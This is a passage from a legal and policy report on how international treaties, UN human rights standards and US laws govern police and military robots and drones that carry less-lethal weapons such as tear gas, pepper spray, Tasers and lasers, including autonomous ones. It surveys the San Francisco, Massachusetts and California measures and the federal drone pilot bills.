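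"Materiel" means equipment, so the exemption does not cover the use of force against people. An army robot that patrolled a base and chose which intruders to pepper-spray would need senior approval. The Pentagon classes pepper spray as non-lethal, and it is also non-kinetic, but the targets would be human. A robot that fired rubber rounds would need approval even if it aimed only at equipment, because rubber rounds are kinetic.

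The directive requires approval but does not ban these weapons, so the officials could allow the pepper-spray robot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to the police, but it offers legislators a workable model because it shows that a government can regulate autonomy in less-lethal weapons without first settling how deadly they are. The US government has opposed binding international rules, which may be consistent with its having the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time.

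### Tear gas and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already regulates riot control agents, one of the main payloads. It defines them as chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Members promise not to use them "as a method of warfare" but may use them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The types and quantities must suit that purpose, and members must declare which agents they hold for riot control.

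Soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not use tear gas against him, partly because of the risk of escalation. Troops who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and may respond with something worse. Another reason is that armies have used tear gas to drive people out of cover and then shoot them, as American forces did in Vietnam.

Drones have brought this practice back. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to force soldiers out of their trenches. In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, confirmed that a grenade shell and soil samples from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS, but it did not assign responsibility. Police in Haryana also dropped tear gas from drones that year, but the treaty's exception for law enforcement probably covered them.

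Cases in between are less clear, because the treaty does not define "method of warfare" or "law enforcement". A 1975 American executive order lets the president approve riot control agents in war for defensive purposes that save lives. Its examples include controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrew and dealing with attackers who hide behind civilians. The first looks much like policing, but the last looks much more like fighting. Israel has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind Israel in its use of drones in Gaza.

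A second dispute is about the devices. The convention treats munitions and equipment as possible chemical weapons, separately from the chemical inside. Michael Crowley, whose research documented the early market in remotely controlled tear gas, argues that some delivery systems release too much gas over too wide an area to be suitable for law enforcement. He wants member states to say which systems the treaty forbids. Large mortar shells are the clearest candidates, since police don't need to fire gas from kilometres away.

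Small drones are a harder case. The treaty does not prohibit release from the air. A National Guard helicopter sprayed tear gas over protesters in Berkeley, California, in 1969. A drone with half a dozen canisters may carry less gas than a line of officers. But several drones making repeated trips could deliver as much as a large munition, and that quantity would be hard to call consistent with dispersing a crowd. Limiting the amount released over a given area in a given time would address this better than a rule about aircraft.

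Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention have narrowed its police exception before. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic-like gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021, over Russia's opposition, members voted that releasing aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. One reason was that nobody can control the dose each person inhales from a cloud. Nobody can control the dose of tear gas from a drone either, though tear gas is much less toxic and the treaty expressly allows police to use it.

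The convention has no rule about who or what selects the target. If software released tear gas on a crowd, the legal questions about purpose, type and quantity would be the same as if an officer had thrown the canister. The convention also requires members to prohibit private people and companies from doing what it forbids states to do. Because it does not define "law enforcement", it is unclear whether the law enforcement exception covers a warehouse owner's pepper-spray drone, and national law has to settle the question.

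### Blinding lasers

The CCW's fourth protocol, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also bans transferring them to any state or non-state entity. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before armies field it in large numbers. It also shows that the CCW can outlaw a weapon because it maims people.

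Drones and robots may still carry lasers that dazzle temporarily. Whether a beam dazzles or burns depends on its power, how far it spreads and how long it stays on the eye. A dazzler that is safe at 50 metres may damage the retina at two. A drone closes that distance quickly, so it would need a rangefinder and software that cut the power as it approaches, even if the suspect runs towards it.

If the software failed and the beam blinded someone, the weapon would probably not breach the ban, because its maker had designed it to dazzle. The protocol requires members to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other laser systems, but it describes this duty mainly in terms of training armed forces. It also counts people as blind only if their vision is worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes, so a person who lost the sight of one eye would not qualify.

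Like the rest of the CCW, the protocol does not govern how police use blinding lasers against rioters, although Australia declared that it understood the protocol to apply in all circumstances. The ban on transfers does apply in peacetime, so a member state may not supply a blinding laser to anyone, including a foreign police force. No comparable protocol covers rubber bullets, although they too can blind people permanently.

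## Human rights standards for force by machine

Human rights law applies to ordinary policing, including protests and arrests, which arms treaties mostly do not cover. It does not ban less-lethal weapons that a person controls remotely or that select their own targets. But it requires whoever uses force to justify it by the circumstances at the time, even when it is unlikely to kill. Software is poorly suited to assessing those circumstances in a crowd.

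### The tests for police force

Most of the rules go back to the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a list of 26 principles that a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. UN bodies have since organised these principles and later court rulings into a few tests, and UN Human Rights requires any use of force to pass all of them.

Legality means that a published law allows the force for a legitimate police purpose. The state must also have authorised the weapon.

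Necessity concerns whether to use force, how much to use and when. The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014) explains that police should try persuasion and warnings first if they can, then use the least force that will work, and only against an immediate threat.

Proportionality limits how much force police may use, even when only greater force would work. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force, with proportionality determining how high an officer may climb. Police may not shoot a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. Nor may they use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey an order.

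Precaution covers what police do before they use force. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to life through poor control and organisation of the operation, though it did not fault the soldiers for shooting.

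Accountability requires reports, independent investigation and a remedy for people whom police wrongly hurt. Superiors are responsible for their officers' unlawful force if they knew or should have known about it and did not do all they could to stop it.

The 1990 principles allow police to use firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. This limit does not apply to pepper spray and Tasers. In a second report in 2014, to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns warned that officers might rely on the label "less lethal" and never ask whether they had used more force than they needed.

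### What UN texts say about machines

The guidance on less-lethal weapons that UN Human Rights drafted in 2019 and published in final form in 2020 has two clauses on force delivered by machine. The first, for designers, explains that police work places "special constraints" on delivering force remotely, because distance reduces the chances of assessing a situation and resolving it peacefully. It calls for "an appropriate measure of human control" but does not define "appropriate". The second says that the authorities that approve weapons should authorise remotely controlled, automatic or autonomous ones only if they can ensure that ordinary use would comply with the law. A police force would therefore have to make its case before buying such a weapon.

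In the 2019 text, both clauses use "should", which the guidance reserves for preferred courses of action, instead of the stronger "shall", which it reserves for requirements. It uses "shall" for the general duty to carry out a legal review before buying any less-lethal weapon.

In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that police at assemblies must never use fully autonomous weapons "where lethal force can be used" without meaningful human intervention. Like the definition agreed in Geneva, this wording leaves it unclear whether a pepper-spray robot is covered. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's rapporteur on freedom of assembly, had proposed a rule that avoids this problem by requiring officers at assemblies to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their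 rule would also exclude semi-autonomous weapons that time their own shots.

The UN's newer protocol for policing protests, *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (Voule, 2024), adds that police should not deploy untested or unproven technologies at protests, and that new ones need independent human rights review and technical testing. An autonomous sprayer would have trouble meeting the testing requirement because volunteers in a training yard will not behave like a frightened crowd.

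Voule also opposes using digital technology to "categorize, profile or remotely identify" people at protests. That rules out face recognition and, read broadly, software that labels someone an intruder, because the label categorizes them. But Voule's stated reason is that such technologies discriminate, so a narrower reading might allow a sensor that reacts to anyone on a fence.

### A person climbs a fence

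Suppose police put up a temporary fence around a parliament during a protest, with a camera and a pepper sprayer on a post behind it. Software detects a woman climbing the fence and can spray her without human approval, which makes the sprayer an autonomous weapon. In 2014, Heyns described a similar system from a German company that automatically released tear gas when intruders ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area.

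| Test | What someone has to judge | What a written rule could cover | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does the law allow this force, here, with this weapon? | Approved weapons and places | Whether she is breaking the law or escaping danger |
| Necessity | Is spray the only way to prevent an imminent injury? | A warning first, then one short burst at most | Whether she means to hurt anyone, or would come down if asked |
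| Proportionality | Does the harm prevented justify the harm caused? | No spraying above a set height | What she could do on the other side, and who is next to her |
| Precaution | Could better planning have avoided this? | Medics on site, open exits, a wind limit | Whether people can hear the warning and have room to move |
| Accountability | Who answers for the decision, and was it justified? | An automatic record and a named commander | Whether the reasons stand up afterwards |

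A camera can reliably establish that a woman is on a fence, but that is not enough to justify spraying her, because UN guidance reserves chemical irritants for imminent threats of injury. If she is sitting on top with a banner, she is at most resisting passively, and police should not spray her. If she is holding a lit petrol bomb, force may well be justified, but some sprays contain flammable solvents and could set her alight.

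A climber's surrender is hard to recognise because the usual sign is raised hands, and hers are already above her head. She might shout that she is coming down, but a microphone would have to pick up her voice over the crowd. Once she starts down, force is no longer necessary and therefore no longer lawful.

People also climb fences to escape a crush. From the post, a woman fleeing the crowd looks much like a woman storming the building, and the crush may be 50 metres out of view. Spraying her could push her, and everyone behind her, back into it. UN Human Rights tells police to consider the risk of a stampede before using any less-lethal weapon on an assembly, and to leave people a safe way out before using gas.

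A deaf protester will miss a machine's spoken warning, though flashing lights and a text display could partly fix this. Someone in a mental health crisis may hear the warning but be unable to act on it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that disabilities vary with time and surroundings, so they do not fit the yes-or-no categories that a digital tool needs. A human officer could also misread a disabled person, but could try a gesture or ask a friend nearby.

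Nearly all the rules in the table cover when not to fire, and none can establish that force is necessary. Software at the fence is therefore better suited to blocking an officer's shots, like a sensor that stops a Taser drone from shocking someone on a ledge, than to deciding when to fire. Wrongly blocking a shot is usually less harmful than wrongly spraying someone, but officers would need another way to respond if the climber really was attacking someone.

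The case for letting software fire is strongest at a site where anyone who got over the fence would immediately endanger lives. Even there, the climber might be a rescuer, and the precaution test would raise the question of why a taller fence had not been built.

### Objections that began with killing

Heyns first addressed deadly weapons, then widened his argument to less-lethal ones. In the General Assembly report he wrote that, on reflection, the word "lethal" unduly restricted the discussion because it left out policing. He noted that police face stricter limits than soldiers and that unmanned systems generally cannot make an arrest. He called for serious consideration of whether such weapons, lethal or less lethal, could be lawful in policing at all, but did not declare them unlawful.

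Human Rights Watch has kept its focus on killing. Its 2014 report *Shaking the Foundations*, produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that fully autonomous weapons threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The group's 2025 report adds the rights to peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Some of these arguments are weaker when the weapon is a pepper sprayer, while others are stronger.

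The right to life allows police to kill only as a last resort to protect life, and Human Rights Watch doubts that software could tell when that point has come. Software may misread a tone of voice or facial expression, or mistake a person's strange behavior in front of a robot for a threat. Human Rights Watch also doubted that a robot could talk someone down. That doubt is less convincing now that software can hold a fluent conversation, though an armed drone may still fail to calm people.

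The last-resort rule on killing does not apply to less-lethal weapons, but machines using them must still interpret people's actions, which may be harder than with lethal force. A rifle aimed at a crowd is a fairly clear sign of deadly danger, while decisions about lesser force depend on interpreting shoves, arguments and half-raised arms. Each mistake would do less damage, but there would probably be more of them. They could also breach other rights, since UN Human Rights says that unnecessary or excessive force can amount to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Amnesty International argues that robots with "less lethal" effects also cannot make lawful decisions about force without meaningful human control.

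The argument about remedy is that nobody may be held responsible for a machine's unlawful use of force. A court cannot punish a robot. A commander is responsible for subordinates' unlawful force only if the commander knew or should have known of it, and a complex machine's behaviour may be unforeseeable. Programmers and manufacturers can also argue that they could not have foreseen it, and in the United States defence contractors have broad immunity.

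The accountability gap looks narrower for a machine that sprays anyone on a fence, because the commander who switches it on can foresee exactly what it will do, than for software that has learned from examples and whose choices nobody can explain. States can close part of the gap because a remedy can be compensation as well as prosecution. A law could make the police force pay for every wrongful spraying without proof of anyone's fault. But few people will hire a lawyer over an injury that fades in three hours, so wrongful uses of less-lethal weapons could continue for a long time before any court examined one.

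Human Rights Watch argues that letting a machine take a life violates human dignity, even if the machine never makes a mistake, because it cannot grasp the value of that life. This argument does not apply well to pepper spray because it is about killing. Heyns extends the concern about dignity to less-lethal force, writing that the use of unmanned systems against striking mineworkers "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment". People accept automatic ticket gates and speed cameras, which also reduce them to data, so the insult must come from a machine deliberately inflicting pain. Surveys of protesters could help to show whether people would find this worse than pain inflicted by an indifferent officer.

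The human rights case against autonomous less-lethal weapons is strongest on freedom of assembly, because gas, spray and rubber rounds are the weapons police normally use on crowds. Human Rights Watch notes that a protest can include pushing and shoving and still be peaceful, and that peaceful protesters may wear helmets or gas masks or carry mock weapons as part of their message. Software trained to find threats could easily flag all of these. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that authorities "must spare no effort" to tell violent people from peaceful ones.

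Human Rights Watch shares EFF's worry that the machines' presence could keep people away from protests. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom used it. Human Rights Watch also observed in 2014 that troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, while robots would not refuse. This argument is weaker for less-lethal weapons. Troops who would refuse to shoot their neighbours may be quite willing to gas them, so replacing them with machines would remove less restraint.

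### The replies

Officers also misjudge people, sometimes fatally. Heyns cites an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one in 25 violent deaths, though some of those killings were lawful. Human Rights Watch accepts that officers commit grave abuses but argues that people, unlike machines, can also respect others' rights and understand the consequences of failing to do so.

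That answer does not settle whether officers or machines would wrongly spray more people. Under the legal tests, a low average error rate is no defence against a particular person's complaint, because the question in each case is whether the force used on that person was necessary. The average does matter when police choose equipment, because the principle of precaution requires them to minimise injuries. A manufacturer that could show its machine made fewer mistakes than officers in real crowds would have a serious argument for using it, at least to check officers' decisions.

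Defenders of autonomous weapons say that machines feel no fear or anger. Human Rights Watch agrees, but replies that machines also lack compassion and the human reluctance to kill. Its evidence for that reluctance comes largely from soldiers in battle and has little bearing on the use of pepper spray, so the defenders have the stronger argument when the weapon is less lethal.

In *McCann* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights excused the soldiers' shooting because of their honest belief that it was necessary, but found fault with the planning of the operation. Software has neither fear nor honest beliefs, so a court hearing a similar case about a machine would probably examine the conduct of the people who planned the operation and chose the settings.

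The most practical reply is to have a person confirm each use. This would meet much of the objection to autonomous weapons, as long as the person has enough time and information to refuse. It would not fully satisfy Heyns. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports his view that even a remotely controlled armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people who need it. At the fence, a remote operator with a loudspeaker and microphone could at least ask the woman why she was climbing.

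### Which texts bind states, and what states owe on private force

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty that binds the many states that have joined it. It protects life, personal security and peaceful assembly, prohibits cruel treatment and requires an effective remedy. The 1990 United Nations principles, the less-lethal guidance and the recommendations in Voule's protocol are not legally binding. The Human Rights Committee's comments carry authority as interpretations of the covenant, but a state does not break the treaty merely by disagreeing with them.

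Heyns calls the 1990 principles "soft law" that is widely accepted as authoritative, but courts can turn such guidance into an obligation. In 2012 the Inter-American Court found that the Dominican Republic had failed to protect the right to life because it had no adequate law on police use of force, and ordered it to write the international standards into its own law. When Heyns examined legislation from 146 countries, he found that many laws stated the necessity and proportionality tests too weakly or left one of them out. In such a country, force used by an officer or a machine could comply with national law and still fall short of the international standard.

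The covenant places its duties on states, so a company whose robot sprays a trespasser does not violate it. The state may violate it by failing to protect people from private violence. UN Human Rights says states must regulate private security companies operating on or from their territory, which would include a firm that flies drones abroad from a domestic control room. Companies doing law enforcement work must promptly report any death or injury their less-lethal weapons cause. Voule adds that police must protect peaceful protesters from private security guards, and that companies should check the human rights effects of police technology when they design and sell it.

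These duties fit a guard company better than a farmer who mounts a sprayer on a barn. The farmer is neither a security company nor an agent of the state, and the reporting rule does not mention him. The state must still protect people on his land from unlawful violence, but the guidance leaves to national law whether he may install the sprayer, what may trigger it and whom he must tell when it injures someone.

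## Laws on police use

American law has few rules written for police machines that choose their own targets. Most existing rules come from states and cities, and most depend on what a drone or robot carries rather than on how autonomous it is. Many places have no rules. In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF says most American police departments have no policies on acceptable uses of drones and robots.

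### Four kinds of rule

The rules follow four designs, which give different answers about a Taser drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires.

| Design | Example | Could police use the piloted Taser drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all weapons | Drone laws in Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin | No |
| Ban on lethal weapons only | North Dakota's drone law of 2015 | Yes |
| Permission with approval and reporting | California's law on military equipment | Yes, if local elected officials approve |
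| Silence | Dallas in 2016 | Yes, within the general limits on police force |

Section 363, a federal restriction on armed drones, also applies in every state, so police may need federal permission even in states marked "yes" in the table.

Total bans are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the drone carries a weapon. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, names Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin among the states that had banned police from arming drones. He also found that state legislators had focused on aircraft, and that no federal agency regulates ground robots the way aviation officials regulate drones. Police in a state with such a ban might therefore still be allowed to mount a Taser on a ground robot.

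North Dakota nearly had a total ban too. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones*, the original bill required warrants for drone surveillance and barred all weapons on drones, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute to allow less-lethal weapons, including Tasers and tear gas. The state's House of Representatives left these weapons legal in 2017. In January 2025, nearly ten years after the state allowed armed drones, the Congressional Research Service found none in service.

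California's law, which took effect in 2022, requires police to list their military equipment, including drones and robots, and publish a policy for its use. The city council or county board then votes on the policy in public and reviews it every year, using a report on how police used the equipment and what complaints they received. This forces a debate before anyone is hurt. But the protection depends on the elected officials' judgement, because the law bans no particular payload and a majority can approve almost anything.

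Police can improvise uses of robots that the rules do not address. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, Governing reports. A rule that covered only payloads would have applied to the gas but not to the pinning, because the robot's own weight held him.

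### The Dallas killing and San Francisco's two votes

Dallas police also improvised. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine other people in a gun battle with police that lasted about 45 minutes, then held out in a parking garage. A little over two hours after the gun battle, police attached a pound of C4 to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. A grand jury later found the killing justified. Common Dreams (2022) described it as the only time American police had used a robot for deadly force.

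The lack of a policy made little legal difference in Dallas. Sinclair quotes law professor Seth Stoughton, who argued that once lethal force is justified, how police deliver it probably doesn't matter in law. By that reasoning, if officers could lawfully have shot Johnson, they could also lawfully have killed him with explosives. This leaves out the earlier question of whether a robot that can approach safely also gives police a reason to keep waiting.

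California's equipment law brought the issue to a vote in San Francisco. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* that the permission covered extreme situations in which lives were at stake and police had no alternative. EFF had urged residents to write to their supervisors opposing the plan. A week after the vote, following a public outcry, the board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots.

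The approval process worked in that San Francisco residents learned of the plan in time to oppose it, a chance nobody in Dallas had. But both San Francisco votes were about lethal force, and the resulting ban does not stop a robot from using gas or a Taser.

Police do not buy everything vendors offer. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had developed specialised claymores (a type of directional mine) to end sieges, and body cameras with face recognition, but that departments didn't want them. His examples show that public opinion can restrain police buyers, but they predate serious investment in school drones and Taser drones, so they don't show that it always will.

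### The California veto and the Massachusetts bill

California's legislature tried to go further than local approval. AB 2681, a bill by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have made it an infraction to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) notes that his explanation repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

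Newsom's example of a robot driving out a barricaded suspect is real, as Lubbock shows, but narrow. It involves a human operator and an armed suspect in a known place, and does not support using drones over a protest or software that picks its own targets. A bill with an exception for sieges would have met most of his stated objection.

Massachusetts came closer to a near-total ban in 2026. The House bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), covers any device that can move or fly and that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands or responds to sensors. This includes both remotely operated and autonomous weapons without defining either. The bill defines "weapon" as any device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury, and its listed examples include chemical irritants and impact projectiles. A Taser would count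 because it is designed to incapacitate.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly made, sold, owned or operated an armed robot would face at least 18 months in custody. Police could use one to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) summarised the second exception as allowing armed robots for "imminent threats", but the exception covers only the destruction of property. A robot could blow open a door to reach a gunman, but it could not use gas or explosives on him.

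The bill would also ban anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person, so pinning a suspect with a robot, as Lubbock police did, would be an offence. Police would have to file quarterly reports of each use of an armed robot, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

The training exception covers the "uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exception itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). Police could read this as allowing them to defuse bombs with an armed robot but not to practise doing so. The ban applies to robots "equipped or mounted with" weapons, so a drone built to injure people by ramming them might fall outside the ban if a court decided that the drone carried no weapon.

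The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Its supporters argued partly from the threat of private attackers, such as a man arrested in Tennessee as he prepared to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb. The bill went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day and was still listed there at the end of August, according to *MA H5444* on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The legislature's formal session had ended on 31 July, the deadline given in the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

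### Section 363

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. The civil penalty can reach $25,000 for each violation. The section makes no exception for police or for weapons that their makers call non-lethal.

The definition of "dangerous weapon" comes from a criminal law about weapons in federal buildings, section 930(g)(2) of title 18 of the US Code. It covers anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury, except a pocket knife with a short blade. A Taser could meet both this definition, which is based on what a weapon can do, and the Pentagon's definition of a non-lethal weapon, which is based mainly on what its designer intended.

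A pistol is plainly a dangerous weapon, so a drone carrying one needs FAA permission. Pepper spray is harder to classify, because most people recover quickly but a few suffer serious harm. In *United States v. Neill* (1999), a federal appeals court treated pepper spray used by a bank robber as a dangerous weapon under a similar definition in the sentencing rules. The FAA could follow that reasoning or decide that spray used by trained police is not "readily capable" of causing serious injury. Until the FAA or a court settles the question, a police force that flies a pepper-spray drone without permission is taking a legal risk.

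Section 363 does not cover ground robots, so it would not have applied in Dallas or Lubbock. It is also unclear whether it applies inside buildings. The section refers to operating a drone, with no mention of location, but the FAA generally does not regulate indoor flights. This matters because much of the interest in less-lethal drones is in using them indoors.

### The pilot programme bill

Two bills in Congress would create a way for police to get permission to use drones with less-lethal weapons. Representative Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* in May 2025 with ten co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a nearly identical bill, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*, in April 2026.

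The FAA would have two months after the bill became law to set up a pilot programme on "nonlethal deescalation" drones for police responding to active shooters. The programme would examine how to validate the weapons, how to train police, and how well the drones work against a gunman indoors. The FAA would report to the House transportation committee within three months of the programme's end, and within another 60 days it would start writing rules under which police could apply to fly the drones. Manufacturers could also seek approval to test the drones and demonstrate them to police.

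The bill sets no length for the programme, so the rules have no real deadline. It also makes the FAA, an aviation regulator, responsible for validating weapons that act on the human body. The FAA may make agreements with the Justice Department and police agencies, but nothing requires it to obtain medical tests or to collect reports on injuries once police start using the drones.

Use is permitted only against an active shooter, defined as someone who is unlawfully killing or trying to kill people with a firearm or explosives, and who would remain a threat to life without an immediate use of force. This excludes a man with a knife, although his is one of the cases in which a Taser drone might most plausibly replace a gun. It also excludes crowds and barricaded suspects who have stopped shooting. The Office of Senator Jim Justice gives "an active shooter or hostage event" as examples of what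 the programme is for, but a hostage-taker who was not trying to kill anyone would not meet the definition.

Nehls's earlier *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2023) would have had the FAA study drones for situations that posed a significant risk to human life and that a suspect might escalate. Those could have included many ordinary sieges and knife incidents, so the later bills are much stricter about when police could use the drones.

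#### "Nonlethal" and "dangerous" at once

The bill reaffirms Section 363's ban on dangerous weapons, but it defines nonlethal drones as those carrying only nonlethal weapons, "including those that may be subject to the definition" of a dangerous weapon. The FAA could therefore approve a weapon as nonlethal even if federal law also classed it as readily capable of killing or seriously injuring someone.

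Section 363 has always allowed the FAA's administrator to grant exceptions to its general ban. The bill keeps that ban and creates a procedure for one kind of exception, so it is less contradictory than it looks. It also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that labelling a weapon nonlethal does not establish how dangerous it is.

The words "may be" leave it unclear whether a Taser or pepper sprayer is a dangerous weapon. If it is, police need FAA permission, which the new procedure would offer only for active shooters. If it isn't, Section 363 does not apply, and nothing in the bill, including the active-shooter limit, would forbid police from flying the same weapon over a protest in states that allow it. Congress could close this gap by requiring approval for every weapon on a police drone, whether or not it is considered dangerous.

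#### No rule on who fires

The bill does not require a person to choose the target or approve each use of force. It describes the drone as "operated by law enforcement" and mentions training for operators, but an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon could be said to operate it. The drone may also carry "targeting sensors". The FAA may well require human control when it writes the rules, since its own rules on drone flight centre on a responsible pilot, but a later administrator could remove that requirement. Putting the requirement in the statute would take only one sentence and would be more secure.

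Neither version has advanced far. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 3598 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or amendments for the House bill, which was still with the aviation subcommittee in mid-July. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes one of them first.

### How American courts judge police force

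Even if police followed all these rules when using an armed robot, a person it hurt could still sue under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Courts treat force that police use to stop or arrest someone as a seizure.

The leading case, *Graham v. Connor* (1989), began when a police officer misread a diabetic man's behaviour. Dethorne Graham went into a shop for orange juice to counter an insulin reaction, saw a long queue and hurried out. The officer thought this looked suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Officers handcuffed Graham and broke his foot. Software trained to spot unusual movement might also have flagged his quick exit.

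The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts with a test. Judges must ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight and regardless of the officer's motives. The most important facts are how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or trying to escape. Courts must also consider that police often make split-second decisions in tense and uncertain conditions. Sinclair points out that this test is somewhat more permissive than the international standard, under which force is a last resort.

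A remote operator has a weaker claim to that allowance. The operator cannot justify force as self-defence, but can still justify it as defence of someone else. Sinclair suggests courts might also consider how good the sensors were, how much the video lagged, and how well the operator communicated with the suspect and with nearby officers. He thinks an operator will often know enough to meet the test.

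He proposes that the more autonomous a machine is, the less lethal its weapons should be. He argues that an autonomous robot should never carry a firearm, but that less-lethal force from one working alongside a human officer would "likely be reasonable". He adapts this reasoning from principles that another scholar, Alan Schuller, devised for weapons of war.

One argument for the legality of police use is that the Constitution requires force to be reasonable, not perfect, so a machine may sometimes make mistakes. Programmers, proponents say, can list the facts that matter, such as whether the suspect is armed or obeying orders and whether bystanders are close, and set thresholds that match the law. They can also make the machine do nothing unless every condition is met, and let its human partner interrupt it. With those limits, and with weapons unlikely to kill, the remaining errors might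 be rare and mild enough for a court to accept.

Much of the conclusion depends on Sinclair's assumption that the machine can judge a scene at least as well as a human patrol officer. If it can, the case for letting it use pepper spray is fairly strong. Without that judgment, predictable behavior doesn't help, because *Graham* requires reasons for using force on the particular person, and a machine that sprays everyone who climbs a fence will also spray people who are running from danger.

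Sinclair would ban any use of force by high-flying patrol drones with no officer really present. The requirement of a human partner would also exclude force by a drone that launches from a rooftop and reaches a suspect before any officer, as Brookhaven's camera drones usually do, because no partner would be beside it to notice a mistake.

Police could not easily avoid the Fourth Amendment by arguing that software, not an officer, used the force. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had parked a lorry across a road in the path of a stolen car, and the driver died when he hit it. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure because police had put the lorry there to stop him. An autonomous sprayer that police place at a fence is similar. A Fourth Amendment claim is weaker if the machine hits a bystander whom nobody meant to stop, and that person might have to rely on ordinary state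 injury law.

Even a good claim may not win damages, because under qualified immunity officers do not pay them unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and very few cases involve armed robots. Suing the city might be easier if the injury came from settings the department had formally adopted, since cities can be liable for their own policies. Sinclair would make police pay for autonomous machines' lethal errors without proof of fault. His proposal does not cover less-lethal errors, even though his rules would normally allow such machines to use only less-lethal force.

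### Ban, moratorium or permission

In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) asks legislators to forbid police drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, whether with Tasers, pepper spray, rubber bullets or "kinetic strikes" such as ramming. Cities and states would also be barred from buying armed drones or robots. San Francisco's policy falls short of this, partly because it leaves out drones.

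Several proposals use parts of this model:

- A New York City bill that Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended to other governments would have barred the city's police from using, or threatening to use, armed robots.
- A bill in the New York State Senate goes further than EFF's demand on some points. Legilist's *S 3049* summarises it as also banning police robots that carry no weapon but could injure someone, and robots used for surveillance. It was in committee in January 2026.
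- In Atlanta, councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari has proposed that the city should neither buy nor accept "weaponized AI systems and autonomous weapons technologies".

Atlanta's proposed H.A.L.T. Act, short for Human Authority over Lethal Technology, may not cover Taser drones as worded. Bakhtiari told WSB-TV that it would ban them (*As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate*, 2026), but a police lawyer could argue that a Taser is not lethal technology and that a drone with a human pilot is neither autonomous nor an AI system. If the council wants to ban Taser drones, it should name them in the text.

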